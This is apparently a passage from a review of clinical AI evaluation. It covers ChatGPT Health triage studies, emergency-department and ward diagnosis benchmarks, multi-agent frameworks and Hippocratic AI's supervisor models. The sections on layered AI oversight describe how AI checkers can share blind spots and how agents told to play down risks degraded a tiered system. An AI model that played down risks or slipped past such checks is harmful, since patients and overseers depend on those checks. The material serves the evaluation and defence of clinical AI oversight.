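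The perfect score is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the 128 responses come from eight vignettes with 16 variants each. If each vignette counts as one independent test, eight successes are compatible with an error rate of up to 31%. A peer reviewer made a similar point about the whole study, noting that most variations hardly changed the answers.

The effect of adding measurements is relevant to moving a system from home to clinic. ChatGPT Health overtriaged 95% of the cases suitable for home care when it had no measurements and 34% when it had them. Measurements did not reduce undertriage of the emergencies, which was 47% without them and 56% with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

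The other result concerns a banner linking to a suicide crisis line. For a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the prompt gave only symptoms and history, but in none of the 16 when the prompt included normal test results. A clinic that connected such a system to its laboratory records could therefore stop the banner from appearing, even if it changed nothing about the banner itself.

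### The dispute over the test

In the published peer review file, reviewers objected that real patients don't write like clinicians, that people with an emergency are more likely to call an ambulance than to ask a chatbot, and that the prompt forced the system to choose one letter from A to D. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that they needed standard wording to isolate the effect of each variation. They also argued that clear, complete vignettes are easier than real messages, so performance with real users is unlikely to be better. OpenAI told Pulse, a British publication for GPs, that the study did not reflect typical use and that it keeps updating the model.

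Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested the objection about forced answers. They gave the 60 vignettes, without the variations, to six newer models: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model answered in four formats. On the four emergency vignettes, the format changed the undertriage rate a great deal:

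| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Undertriage |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One letter, with explanation and confidence | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Patient's own style | Free text | 50% |
| Patient's own style | One letter only | 21% |

Every free-text answer scored as undertriage had recommended same-day care. The scale has no same-day level, so the language models that scored the answers put them under "24–48 hours". For the patient with symptoms of ketoacidosis, the typical advice was to check glucose and ketones now, be seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not take them. When the tested models had to answer the same message with one letter, they always chose the emergency department.

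This is a convincing objection to treating 52% as the rate at which ChatGPT Health misses emergencies, but the asthma result is harder to dismiss. A doctor who reviewed answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not accept that the emergency department was the only defensible choice for that patient. Even so, when the prompt included the measurements, the newer models chose the emergency department in all 12 runs with the original format, while ChatGPT Health chose it in 3 of 16, a gap that the forced letter alone can't explain.

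Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health itself. The models wrote a new answer for each format, so the researchers could not fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how it was scored. In an earlier experiment with a different asthma case, the format had the opposite effect. GPT-5.2 chose emergency care in 4 of 25 runs when it had to pick a letter and in all 25 when it could write freely.

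Neither group let the model ask questions and get answers, as a telephone nurse would. Ramaswamy and colleagues cite research that found that people who use chatbots leave out symptoms and misapply correct advice. Healthcare Brew (2026) reported that a British study of general chatbots, which used a different design, also found wrong triage in most cases. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji argues that real-world triage is the decisive test for these systems and that human clinicians still do better at it.

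### Urgency in the emergency department

A triage nurse in an emergency department can see the patient and take a pulse, so a model there gets better information. Many hospitals would prefer a small model that runs on their own computers and keeps patient data in the building. Two benchmarks have compared such models.

*Small Language Models for Emergency Departments Decision Support* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models, including versions of Llama 3, Qwen2, Mistral and Phi-3. The tests used medical exam questions, questions about research papers and a set of medical abstracts. Microsoft's Phi3-small-8k did best on the questions, scoring 60% and 64% on the two exam sets and 78% on the research questions. General models tended to beat those with extra medical training. Because the tests used no patient records, the results reflect medical knowledge and reading, and are weak evidence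 of whether a model can triage patients.

In *Locally Deployable Small Language Models for Emergency Department Decision Support*, Zhang, Guo and Gong (2026) used 2,083 real cases from the MIMIC-IV database to compare eight small models with two commercial ones, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They fine-tuned the small models (trained them further on examples of the task) and gave the Claude models only a prompt. The triage task used the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 for patients who need immediate lifesaving treatment to 5 for those who need only an examination.

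| Task | Best small model | Its score | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact triage level | Qwen3-4B | 66.0% | 62.7% |
| Triage level exact or one step too urgent | Qwen3-4B | 80.6% | 82.5% |
| Specialist referral | Mistral-7B | 75.2% | 71.0% |
| Diagnosis | Mistral-7B | 68.8% | 74.4% |

Of the 33 level 1 patients in the test set, the fine-tuned Mistral-7B identified 8 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified none, assigning 30 to level 2 and 3 to level 3. A nurse would probably notice a patient who had stopped breathing, whatever the software recommended. The result would matter much more if a hospital used the model to order the queue before a nurse had seen anyone.

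Zhang and colleagues' choice of cases also limits what the scores can show. They took the patient histories from discharge notes, which doctors write after the hospital stay, so the models received a tidier account than any triage nurse hears. They also excluded patients recorded as deceased, who may have included some of those for whom undertriage mattered most. Only 12 patients were at level 4 and none at level 5, so the benchmark can barely measure how a model handles minor problems.

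An exact match of 66% may be better than it sounds, because answers were scored against the triage level in the hospital's record, and clinicians often disagree about levels. In *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?*, a study of children, nurses matched the physicians' level in 53% of cases, the older model ChatGPT 4o in 76% and Grok 3 in 47%.

### Diagnosis on a ward in Johannesburg

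Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, collected 539 inpatient records from Chris Hani Baragwanath Academic Hospital, a large public hospital in Johannesburg. Pairs of specialists worked out the correct diagnosis in 300 of them. The researchers had picked 139 of these largely at random and the other 161 because the models disagreed most with the ward's doctors. They tested ten models:

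- OpenAI's GPT-5.1, GPT-5 Mini, o3 and o4-mini
- Google's Gemini 3 Pro (Preview), Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash
- Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1
- xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning

A jury of three language models scored each diagnosis from 1 to 5 against the specialists' answer. All ten models tested had a higher average score than the diagnoses the ward's doctors recorded during routine care. On a combined score for diagnosis, alternatives considered and safety, the models ranged from 2.87 (Claude Opus 4.1) to 3.35 (GPT-5.1), while the ward's doctors scored 2.50.

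On the jury's original scores, 10% to 18% of each model's diagnoses could have led to serious harm if doctors had acted on them, compared with 20% to 23% of the ward's. However, the jury was about a point stricter than human specialists. After Bassett and colleagues adjusted the scores to match human judgement and set a new cut-off, the models' rates fell to between 0% and 2%, with two models at zero.

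Some of the models' apparent errors may have been mistakes by the specialists. More senior panels reviewed the 20 cases where the models and the first panels disagreed most, and by their assessment, nine of the ten models did better than the first panels. The senior doctors could see the models' answers, which may have influenced them.

The comparison with the ward favours the models in one respect. They read a completed record, and the researchers had excluded cases that lacked an essential test, such as a suspected stroke without a brain scan, so a doctor had already suspected the right kind of illness and ordered the right test. The sepsis alarm's results benefited similarly from clinicians' suspicions. The study can't show how well these models would do on the first evening, when somebody has to decide which scan to order.

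The researchers mistakenly supplied the radiology reports as images too small for a person to read, and noticed only while analysing the senior panels' results. When they repeated the test with legible reports, six of the seven models they compared improved, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 2.90 to 3.28. A hospital that sends its reports in a different format could see a similar drop in performance without noticing. The two Claude models returned a diagnosis in only about 65% of cases, mainly because they accepted no more than 100 images at a time.

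### The same models in two settings

Only GPT-5 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 made no dangerous diagnoses after the adjustment. GPT-5 Mini also powered ChatGPT Health when it undertriaged half of its emergency prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified none of the 33 most urgent emergency patients. A hospital that chose either model for its safety record on the Johannesburg ward would have had no warning of these failures.

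The comparison is rough because the scoring differed and ChatGPT Health may add its own instructions to the underlying model. The results probably differ mainly because naming an illness and judging its urgency are different tasks. In the ketoacidosis case, ChatGPT Health named the condition correctly even when it told the patient to wait a day or two. That answer would score well for diagnosis in a ward study. Someone has already decided that a ward patient needs a hospital bed, so a test of ward diagnosis doesn't measure the judgement of urgency that a caller's safety depends on.

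OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released newer generations since these tests. Newer models don't necessarily do much better on average. The six that Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested gave an acceptable answer to 81.8% of the original prompts, compared with 80.0% for ChatGPT Health, though they did improve on the asthma case with measurements. An update can therefore fix a particular dangerous error while the average hardly changes, and it could introduce one in the same way.

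### Why average accuracy hides dangerous errors

Average accuracy counts every patient equally, so a rare group has little effect on it. Level 1 patients made up about 8% of the emergency benchmark's test set, so a model could misjudge all of them and still score about 92%. If 1% of a telehealth service's callers have an emergency, missing half of those emergencies lowers accuracy by half a percentage point.

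*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports undertriage rates for questions about breathing problems, both overall and for high-risk cases. ChatGPT-5.5 undertriaged 4.7% of all cases and 8% of high-risk cases. Gemini 3.5 Flash undertriaged 9.3% and 16%, and Grok 4.1 undertriaged 13.3% and 22%. With only 50 high-risk cases per model, the exact rates are uncertain.

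The mix of cases can also inflate a score. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, six models averaged 89% accuracy, but half of the 50 vignettes described patients who needed immediate emergency care. A rule that sent everyone to the emergency department would have scored 50% on these vignettes with no undertriage, but it would score only 1% on a telephone line where 1% of callers have an emergency.

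### How the cost of each error changes

Any triage system can reduce undertriage by sending more people to urgent care. How far it should go depends on the cost of each kind of error. Let *p* be the chance that a patient has an emergency, *U* the harm of missing one and *O* the harm of a false alarm. Urgent care is the better choice when the expected harm of waiting is greater, that is, when *pU* > (1 − *p*)*O*. Rearranging gives

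$$p > \frac{O}{O + U}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that missing an emergency on a telephone line is 200 times as bad as sending a caller to hospital unnecessarily, because nobody will check on the caller afterwards. The line should then send in anyone whose chance of an emergency is above 1 in 201, or about 0.5%. In an emergency department, a false alarm at the highest level takes the resuscitation team away from someone else, while nurses can reassess a patient who has to wait. If a miss there is only ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 in 11, or about 9%. A system that used the telephone threshold in the emergency department would summon the team far too often, and one that used the emergency department's threshold on the telephone line would tell callers with a 5% chance of an emergency to stay at home.

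On a ward, the choice is more often between treatments, and a wrong choice in either direction can injure the patient. Treating a clot that isn't there risks bleeding, and missing a real one can be fatal. The threshold for treating therefore depends on the drug as well as the setting.

The right level of care sometimes depends on local services, so the same advice from a model could be right in one town and wrong in another. *Clinical Guidelines Evidence for Vignette Gold Standards*, the file that explains the answers in the ChatGPT Health test, discusses a patient with two brief episodes of arm numbness, a possible warning of stroke. A visit to a specialist clinic within 24 hours is acceptable if an appointment is guaranteed. Otherwise, the safe choice is the emergency department.

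A general language model used through a prompt has no numeric threshold that a hospital can adjust, as it can with a sepsis alarm, so the hospital has to reword the prompt and measure the effect. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested an instruction to reason like a frontline clinician and to consider a condition's seriousness separately from its urgency. With it, GPT-5.3 Instant reached 90% accuracy, the highest in their study, though on a single run. With the same instruction, both Claude models did slightly worse when they used extended reasoning, mainly because they overtriaged more patients who had reported only symptoms.

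## Modular agent frameworks in laboratory tests

Most tests in the previous section gave one model a single prompt. Developers claim that modular agent frameworks stay accurate when many tasks arrive at once, carry information reliably between stages of care, and use layers of AI agents to catch each other's mistakes. Researchers have tested all three claims, but almost entirely on synthetic tasks, benchmarks and old records.

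### Accuracy under load

A hospital-wide agent may be nearly idle at 4 a.m. and have dozens of requests at 10 a.m. Klang, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Orchestrated multi agents sustain accuracy under clinical-scale workloads*, simulated this at Mount Sinai in New York with three kinds of task:

- finding research abstracts in an index of about 235,000 cancer papers;
- copying specified fields out of a discharge note;
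- calculating a drug dose, for instance from the patient's weight.

They mixed these tasks in batches of 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80. In the single-agent design, one model received the whole batch and could use every tool. In the other, an orchestrator sent each task to a separate worker, a copy of the same model with only one tool, and then merged the answers. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the expected text exactly, apart from capitals and spacing.

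As batch size rose from five to 80, average accuracy across four models fell from 90.6% to 65.3% with an orchestrator and from 73.1% to 16.6% with a single agent. GPT-4.1-mini did best, staying between 91.4% and 96% at every batch size with an orchestrator, but it fell from 96% to 33.9% as a single agent.

This is probably because a single agent has to find the few lines relevant to each task among the text of all the others, while a worker receives only its own task. The crowded context also requires more processing. For 80 tasks, GPT-4.1-mini processed about 3.9 million tokens (word fragments) as a single agent and 60,000 with an orchestrator. The orchestrator took about three times as long as the single agent for five tasks, but little more than a third as long for 80.

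However, the two designs differed in more than one way, because each worker had only one task as well as only one tool. A hospital could also keep the context short by giving a single agent all the tools and calling it once for each of the 80 tasks, but Klang and colleagues did not test that arrangement. Their results are strong evidence against putting 80 tasks into one prompt, but much weaker evidence for specialised modules. Some of the gap may also come from the two weakest models, Llama-2-70B and Qwen-3-8B, which often returned no usable answer to large single-agent batches.

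Even the best result included about 7 wrong answers in a batch of 80, although exact matching may have counted some harmless differences in wording as errors. That error rate may be tolerable in a literature search but not in drug doses.

The experiment also shows that hospitals have to test for differences in workload between care settings. GPT-4.1-mini, working as a single agent, was 96% accurate with five tasks, so a pilot in a quiet clinic would not have revealed how sharply its accuracy would fall in a busy emergency department.

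Mount Sinai's *Orchestrated Multi-Agent AI Systems Outperforms Single Agents in Health Care* also argues that an orchestrator helps hospitals investigate errors, because they can log which tool each worker called, what it returned and how the final answer was put together. However, developers can log a single agent's tool calls too. Mount Sinai plans to test the design next in clinical settings with real-time patient data.

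Modular designs look less attractive when a system handles one case at a time. *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* (2026) found modest performance gains, with more than ten times the token use and more than twice the waiting time. *Agentic systems in computational pathology*, a review, cites a benchmark in which accuracy rose by a statistically insignificant 0.5% to 8.9%, while token use was 10 to 100 times as high.

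The content of the modules seems to matter more than their number. *Orchestrator multi-agent clinical decision support system for secondary headache diagnosis* tested whether models could spot warning signs that a headache has a dangerous cause. Dividing the work did not reliably help with simple questions, but it did when the prompts included clinical guidelines. Small and medium-sized models improved most, so hospitals that want to run a small model on their own computers may benefit most from a modular design.

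### Handover between stages of care

Each stage of radiotherapy depends on the one before. Doctors choose the treatment, scan the patient, outline the tumour and nearby organs, plan the dose and deliver it over days or weeks. They may need to make a new plan if the patient's anatomy changes, and they watch for side effects after treatment. *RadOnc-Agent* (Jiang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework at Mayo Clinic Arizona that connects 26 functions along this pathway. Seventeen do the work of a particular stage, such as outlining organs, and nine are general utilities, such as finding a patient's implants in the record.

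A request passes through the framework as follows:

1. A clinician types a request in ordinary language.
2. The controller, which is the orchestrator and runs on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, reads a list of the available functions and the inputs each one needs. It chooses one and writes a structured call.
3. A dispatch layer checks that the function exists, that the call has every required input, and that the patient, treatment course and plan match the open session. It blocks any call that fails.
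4. Specialist software does the work and returns the result, labelled with its source and the patient's identifiers, so that later functions can use it.

The dispatch checks are fixed rules in ordinary code and do not depend on the language model's judgement. Jiang and colleagues measured their effect by inserting the wrong patient, course or plan identifier in 360 test runs. With the checks on, none of the mismatched calls went through. With the checks off, 343 did, because the system detected only 19 of the mismatches. They also withheld a required input in 1,560 runs. The controller tried to proceed in 44 of them, and the dispatch layer blocked all 44. These results are good evidence that central verification works for hazards such as mismatched identifiers and missing inputs.

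The controller also chose the right function in 98.79% of 7,800 runs, which repeated 2,600 synthetic requests three times each. Accuracy fell to 96.73% for requests that the researchers wrote to be easily confused with a neighbouring function.

To test handovers, they wrote 200 scenarios that each needed several functions in the right order, and ran each one three times. The framework completed 96.5% of the runs. When the researchers erased its memory of the patient and earlier results after every turn, completion fell to 84%. The 21 incomplete runs in the main test had four causes:

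| Cause | Runs |
|---|---|
| An earlier result did not reach the function that needed it | 9 |
| The framework skipped a required step or took steps in the wrong order | 6 |
| Specialist software stayed unavailable | 4 |
| A missing input was never supplied | 2 |

Most of the failures therefore came from the connections between functions. Longer chains also failed more often. Scenarios that covered the whole pathway needed about seven function calls each, and 92.67% of their runs finished, compared with nearly 98% for shorter scenarios. If each call succeeded 98.79% of the time, independently of the others, about 92% of the longer runs and 94% of the shorter ones would finish. This calculation closely matches the result for the longer scenarios but underestimates the result for the shorter ones, so accuracy on single requests did not reliably predict how whole workflows would do.

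The researchers then tested the framework on the records of 60 real patients. Each record supplied two workflows, one from the treatment decision to planning and one from planning to a possible change of plan. The framework attempted each workflow three times and completed 348 of the 360 runs (96.67%), with 112 of the 120 workflows completed on all three attempts. Identifiers failed to carry over in 3 of 354 handovers. The framework lost the patient's context in 5 runs but never mixed information from two patients.

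A run counted as "completed" if every required function returned output in a readable format, so a badly drawn outline of an organ would still count. One function was compared with doctors' decisions. It flagged 22 of the 24 patients whose doctors later changed the plan, and 3 of the 36 whose doctors did not. These figures measure only agreement with the doctors, whose decisions may not have been the best ones.

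Jiang and colleagues may also have made the handovers easier by including only patients whose scans, plans and doses they could reliably link. Each workflow needed only two functions. They explain that a test of the whole pathway would need data from four separate computer systems, often with different identifiers and timestamps. The same problem arises when a patient moves from a ward to another organisation's clinic, usually without a shared treatment number to connect the records. The 96.67% is therefore probably too high for handovers between care settings.

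### Layers of AI checks

Fixed rules can catch a wrong identifier but not bad medical advice. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, tested whether a hierarchy of AI agents could do so. Their system, TAO, imitates the way a nurse refers a difficult case to a doctor and the doctor refers it to a specialist:

1. A recruiter agent reads the case and lists the expertise it needs, such as a pharmacist or a cardiologist.
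2. A router agent assigns each expert to one of three tiers. Tier 1 screens for obvious risks, tier 2 gives a specialist review, and tier 3 handles the most complex cases. The tiers have at most three, two and one agents.
3. Each agent in the lowest tier rates the risk, states its confidence, explains its reasoning and says whether the case should go higher. Agents in the same tier can discuss the case.
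4. If any agent in the tier asks for escalation, or the tier agrees on it, the case goes to the next tier, whose agents can accept it or send it back with comments.
5. A final agent reads all the opinions and gives a risk level and a recommendation. The system can also ask for a human to review the case.

All the "experts" are general language models with different instructions. The recruiter and router run only once, at the start. If the router puts no agent in tier 2, a tier 1 agent that later finds something alarming has nowhere to send the case. Tier 2 also accepted only 85% of the escalations from tier 1, and tier 3 accepted only 70% of those from tier 2.

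Kim and colleagues compared TAO with ten other methods. Five used a single model in different ways, four combined several agents, for instance by voting or debate, and one adjusted its team to the difficulty of the case. These are the results with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| Benchmark | What it tests | TAO | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Red Teaming | Medical prompts that tend to provoke unsafe, false or privacy-breaching answers | 64.6% | 60.6% |
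| SafetyBench | Multiple-choice questions on physical and mental health | 92.0% | 91.3% |
| Medical Triage | Choosing whom to treat according to a given ethical principle | 62.0% | 57.1% |
| MM-SafetyBench | Resisting pairs of text and images designed to draw out unsafe advice | 90.3% | 89.2% |
| MedSafetyBench | Handling unethical medical requests, on a scale of 1 to 5 | 4.85 | 4.81 |

TAO came first on all five benchmarks, but the margins are small, and on each the variation in its score overlaps with that of at least one of the best rivals. With OpenAI's o3, TAO led on three, tied on one and lost on one. The MedSafetyBench result is also hard to interpret, because Kim and colleagues describe the score as a measure of harmfulness, with lower scores safer, but rank higher scores as better.

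None of these benchmarks tests what a hospital would most want to know. The triage benchmark measures whether a model follows a principle such as fairness when it allocates care, but it does not measure undertriage. A good score is therefore weak evidence that TAO would have caught the asthma attack that ChatGPT Health usually misjudged.

The researchers also removed or changed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. Removing all the tier 1 agents lowered the score most, and removing the tier 3 agent lowered it least. Putting the strongest models in tier 1 worked almost as well as using them everywhere. This fits the design, since no later tier reviews a case that tier 1 passes as harmless. Using a cheap model for first screening would therefore be a poor way for a health system to save money. When the researchers instructed some agents to play down risks, TAO's score fell, but by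 less than the scores of two other multi-agent systems.

They also asked six doctors to work through 20 triage scenarios. TAO got 8 right on its own and 12 with the doctors' feedback. The feedback corrected four wrong answers and made no right answers wrong. If feedback were as likely to make an answer wrong as to correct it, all four changes would be improvements one time in sixteen, so the result is encouraging but far from conclusive. The doctors agreed moderately about when a human needed to step in, but hardly at all about whether TAO had dealt with the main safety risks.

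Layered checks also take time. On a sample triage case, TAO took about 23 seconds and a plain prompt took about 2. Nobody would notice that delay with a discharge letter, but the telephone agents in the next section have to respond while a patient waits.

A more basic problem is that the layers may miss the same errors. Suppose each of three checkers misses 10% of errors. If their misses are independent, all three miss only 1 error in 1,000. But if half of each checker's misses have a common cause, such as a gap in the training of the model they all run on, all three miss about 5% of errors, or fifty times as many. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this risk, especially for agents built on the same model. The planned national supervisory agent, which a later section covers, would also have to address it.

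Other studies report mixed results for such checks. In *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks*, safeguards inside the agents removed 89.9% of hallucinations, but hallucinations remained common. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, a review, reports that single agents hallucinated in 8% to 15% of outputs, and that combining cross-checks between agents with source lookup brought the rate close to zero. Those experiments used synthetic or hand-picked cases, and nobody has tested whether the improvement holds at other hospitals.

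### How tested modules can be unsafe together

Suppose a ward's record module saves a patient's medication list at 8 a.m. on the day he goes home. At 11 a.m. a scan shows a clot in his leg, and the ward doctor starts him on rivaroxaban, a blood thinner. A week later he sees a clinic doctor about a painful knee, and she considers naproxen, a common painkiller. She uses the medication module to check whether naproxen is safe with his other drugs. The module finds no conflict because it checks the 8 a.m. list, which doesn't include rivaroxaban, and taking the two drugs together can cause serious bleeding.

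Every module worked as tested. The record module reproduced the saved list accurately, the medication module gave the right answer for that list, and the orchestrator chose the right module. Dispatch checks like those in RadOnc-Agent would allow the call because the list is present and belongs to the right patient. Three tiers of AI reviewers reading the same list would probably approve the answer too.

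An example with invented numbers shows how the risk changes between settings. Suppose the record module copies 99% of medication lists correctly, and the medication module gives the right answer for 99% of the lists it receives. Together they should be right about 98% of the time. Perhaps 1% of lists are out of date on the ward, where staff update them all day, but at the first clinic visit after discharge it might be 10%. If every outdated list leads to a wrong answer, the two modules are right for about 97% of patients on the ward and 88% in the clinic. The developers' tests would give the same 99% for each module in both settings, because they compare each module's output with its input, not with what the patient is taking.

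*The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) used real patient records from 2,400 cases of four abdominal illnesses, including appendicitis and pancreatitis. Systems with several agents generally did better than single agents. But a system built from the best component for each step did significantly worse at diagnosis, with 67.7% correct, even though its information accuracy was 85.5%. A hospital that chose each module by its individual test score could end up with a worse system than one that tested whole combinations.

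Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Beyond Component Testing* that developers have to test the whole sequence of steps in realistic conditions. Failures often come from interactions among the planner, memory, tools and users, which tests of separate components leave out. Of the 262 papers they reviewed on testing AI agents and similar systems, only 14 dealt mainly with whether a system stays valid over time, so outdated information is one of the least studied hazards.

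They suggest measuring the age of each piece of information when the system uses it. In their invented example, an agent drafts advice from kidney test results that are 105 minutes old, and a monitor blocks the advice because the limit is 60 minutes. They point out that age is only a rough guide, since recent information can be wrong and old information can still be right. A 24-hour limit would have caught the week-old list in the clinic, but not the same list at noon on the day of discharge, when it was four hours old and already wrong.

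A better check would test whether the patient's prescriptions have changed since the module saved the list. That is fairly easy inside one hospital, but a clinic in another organisation may not have access to the ward's orders. The clinic would then need a different control, such as a nurse going through the drugs with the patient.

### Checking a workflow again after a local change

Hospitals often rearrange a framework's steps when they bring it into a new setting. They can check some of these changes without running the system. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that treats an agent's workflow as a graph, in which the points are steps and the arrows show which step can follow which. The program reads the graph directly from software built with any of four common toolkits (LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Google ADK) and checks it for six kinds of defect,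 such as a dead end where a task silently stops, a loop with no exit, or a workflow with no human step.

A framework might draft a drug order, send it to a pharmacist for review and then place it. If the emergency department adds an urgent branch that goes straight from the draft to the order, the workflow still passes Agentproof's basic check, which tests only whether there is a human step somewhere. The pharmacist on the routine branch satisfies it. A stricter, optional check removes every human step from the workflow graph and searches for any remaining route from the start to the ordering tool. This check would find the urgent branch and display its path. The hospital could then add a doctor's signature to that branch or decide not to use it.

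Because the program examines every path, it can find faults on routes that testers don't try. In one workflow, it found that a review could be missing after an agent drafted an email, which random trial runs had not revealed. It checked a graph of 5,000 steps in about a tenth of a second, which is fast enough to use after every change. However, there is little evidence of its value in practice, because Xavier and colleagues wrote all 18 test workflows themselves and deliberately included typical defects. Five workflows had structural faults and ten had no human step, but these counts don't measure how common such defects are in hospitals.

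The program is much less useful for local changes that leave the order of steps alone:

| Local change | What a new check of the graph can show |
|---|---|
| A new branch, or the removal of a review step | Whether any path now avoids human review or leads nowhere |
| Permission for a module to use another tool | Whether that tool can be reached without human review |
| A reworded prompt | Nothing about the quality of the new output |
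| A different alarm threshold | Nothing about missed cases or false alarms |
| A different clinical guideline | Nothing about whether the advice suits the patients |

When ECU Health shortened its discharge summaries by changing a prompt, for example, the graph would have looked the same before and after.

Even for changes to the steps, a pass gives only limited assurance. In LangGraph workflows, the program identifies a human step by the word "human" in its name. It could therefore raise a false alarm about a step called "pharmacist review" and might accept a step called "human summary" that a language model carries out. It also cannot check whether the pharmacist has time to read the order. Its rules can limit the number of steps between two events but not the number of minutes, so a hospital could not use it to require a medication list from the past hour.

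Some frameworks can add agents or reorder steps while running, and checks made before such a change no longer apply. Agentproof supports only four toolkits, so hospitals that use Epic's Agent Factory would need a version that can read Agent Factory workflows.

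## Telephone agents with a shared set of safety checks

Hippocratic AI, an American company, runs layered AI checks on telephone calls with real patients. Its agents follow up after hospital stays, check on people with long-term illnesses, book appointments and deliver some test results. Each use has its own script, but the same system, Polaris, runs the conversation and the safety checks. *Perfecting Human—AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues, 2026), written entirely by company employees, describes Polaris in detail and reports that it has handled more than 10 million patient calls.

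According to Hippocratic AI's *Stay ahead of safe healthcare AI*, the agents do not diagnose or prescribe, and they pass calls to a licensed nurse when needed. This limits the harm they can do, but an agent can still give bad advice about a medicine or fail to recognise an emergency.

### From parking directions to urgent appointments

WellSpan Health, which serves parts of Pennsylvania and Maryland, used the system for nearly 2 million conversations between September 2024 and September 2025. The agent called 11,000 patients about normal mammogram results and coached others on preparing for a colonoscopy. It also answered the telephone for primary care practices. At first it answered only questions about opening hours, directions and parking. WellSpan later let it book routine and acute appointments, and it eventually handled more than half of all appointments made by telephone.

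Mukherjee and colleagues present this as an extension based on "validated performance". The WellSpan results they report cover staffing, completed calls and patient satisfaction, which averaged between 8.65 and just over 9 out of 10. None of these measures would reveal a missed emergency. In *MATRIX*, Lim, He and colleagues (2025) similarly complain that tests of clinical conversation concentrate on fluency and finishing the task. Several of the researchers work for Ufonia, which makes its own clinical telephone agent.

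Callers mention symptoms in 2.74% of Hippocratic AI's scheduling calls. One woman who called to book an appointment described several recent falls, a blow to the head, severe weakness and a painful hip, and the agent transferred her to a member of staff. An agent that can offer such a caller either an urgent or a routine appointment is doing triage. Evidence that it answers administrative questions correctly, such as where to park, does little to show that it can do this safely.

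### How Polaris checks a call

Suppose the agent rings a man with kidney disease three days after he leaves hospital, and he mentions that he takes ibuprofen for his knee. Polaris would handle the call roughly as follows:

1. Speech recognition turns his words into text. If he gives a one-word answer, a second model checks for words that sound alike, such as "five" and "fine". If the text is doubtful, the agent asks a specific question, for instance about the name of the drug.
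2. The core model, a large language model, conducts the conversation.
3. More than thirty supervisor models each look for a narrow kind of problem. One set covers medicines, including over-the-counter drugs that are unsuitable for the patient's condition. It should recognise that ibuprofen can damage his kidneys further and steer the core model's reply. Other supervisors check laboratory results and vital signs, confirm the patient's identity, or decide whether a person should take over.
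4. Before a sensitive action, the system can pause the conversation while a slower check finishes.
5. A tool layer carries out actions such as booking a visit or transferring the call. It checks the inputs beforehand and the result afterwards.
6. After the call, other models reread the whole transcript and correct the written record.

Mukherjee and colleagues give no general rule for what happens when the models disagree. In most cases a supervisor guides the core model, but the escalation supervisors "gate" high-risk cases, which suggests that they can override it. When the agent quotes an insurance policy, a checking model can force a revision if the source doesn't support the answer. Mukherjee and colleagues do not explain how Polaris would resolve a conflict between two supervisors, for example if one's output was to stop a drug until a nurse called back and the other's was to avoid missing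 a dose.

Appointment errors are the easiest to catch because the hospital's scheduling system shows whether a visit was booked. In audited calls, the agent wrongly told 0.49% of patients that it had booked a visit. A checker that looks up each booking during the call reduced this to 0.13%. Checks after the call found the remaining errors within minutes, so staff could ring the patients back. Checkers have no equivalent database for whether a patient's breathlessness is dangerous, so success with bookings is weak evidence that they can catch errors about symptoms.

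The company also reports large gains on clinical tasks:

| Task | Error rate, core model alone | Error rate, full system |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory results and vital signs | 1.5% | 0.01% |
| Medicines | 3.1% | 0.01% |
| Handing over to a human | 7.4% | 0.07% |

These improvements are far larger than those in the laboratory tests of layered checking described earlier. That may be because each supervisor has a narrow task and specialist training, whereas the laboratory system used general models with different instructions. But Mukherjee and colleagues do not report how many calls each figure covers, or how they measured the core model alone when patients were speaking to the full system.

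Specialist supervisors can still make the same mistake if they all read the same faulty transcript. The company's speech recognition got 7.76% of words wrong on its own medical test recordings, about half the rate of a leading commercial product. Mukherjee and colleagues argue that many apparent errors of reasoning begin with a misheard word. In an audit of the forms the agent fills in during calls, 60% of the calls with an error had a problem outside the form-filling model, either in speech recognition or in the application's set-up. In some of these calls, nobody had configured form filling for that use. A hospital that adds a new kind of call therefore needs to check the set-up as well as the models.

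The company also makes both the agent and its supervisors, an arrangement that the independent supervision planned in the ADVOCATE programme would avoid.

### Nurses in place of patients

To test Polaris, Hippocratic AI paid clinicians to ring the agent in place of patients. Mukherjee and colleagues report 306,965 test interactions with 6,527 US clinicians, of whom 6,294 were nurses and 233 were physicians. The calls covered routine care coordination, medicines, education about chronic disease, and emergencies that the agent should have handed to a human. Three tiers of people reviewed them:

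1. The clinician on the telephone flagged anything that seemed unsafe.
2. The company's own nurses decided whether the concern was valid and how serious it was.
3. Physicians in emergency medicine and primary care, whom the company describes as independent, ruled on the complex cases.

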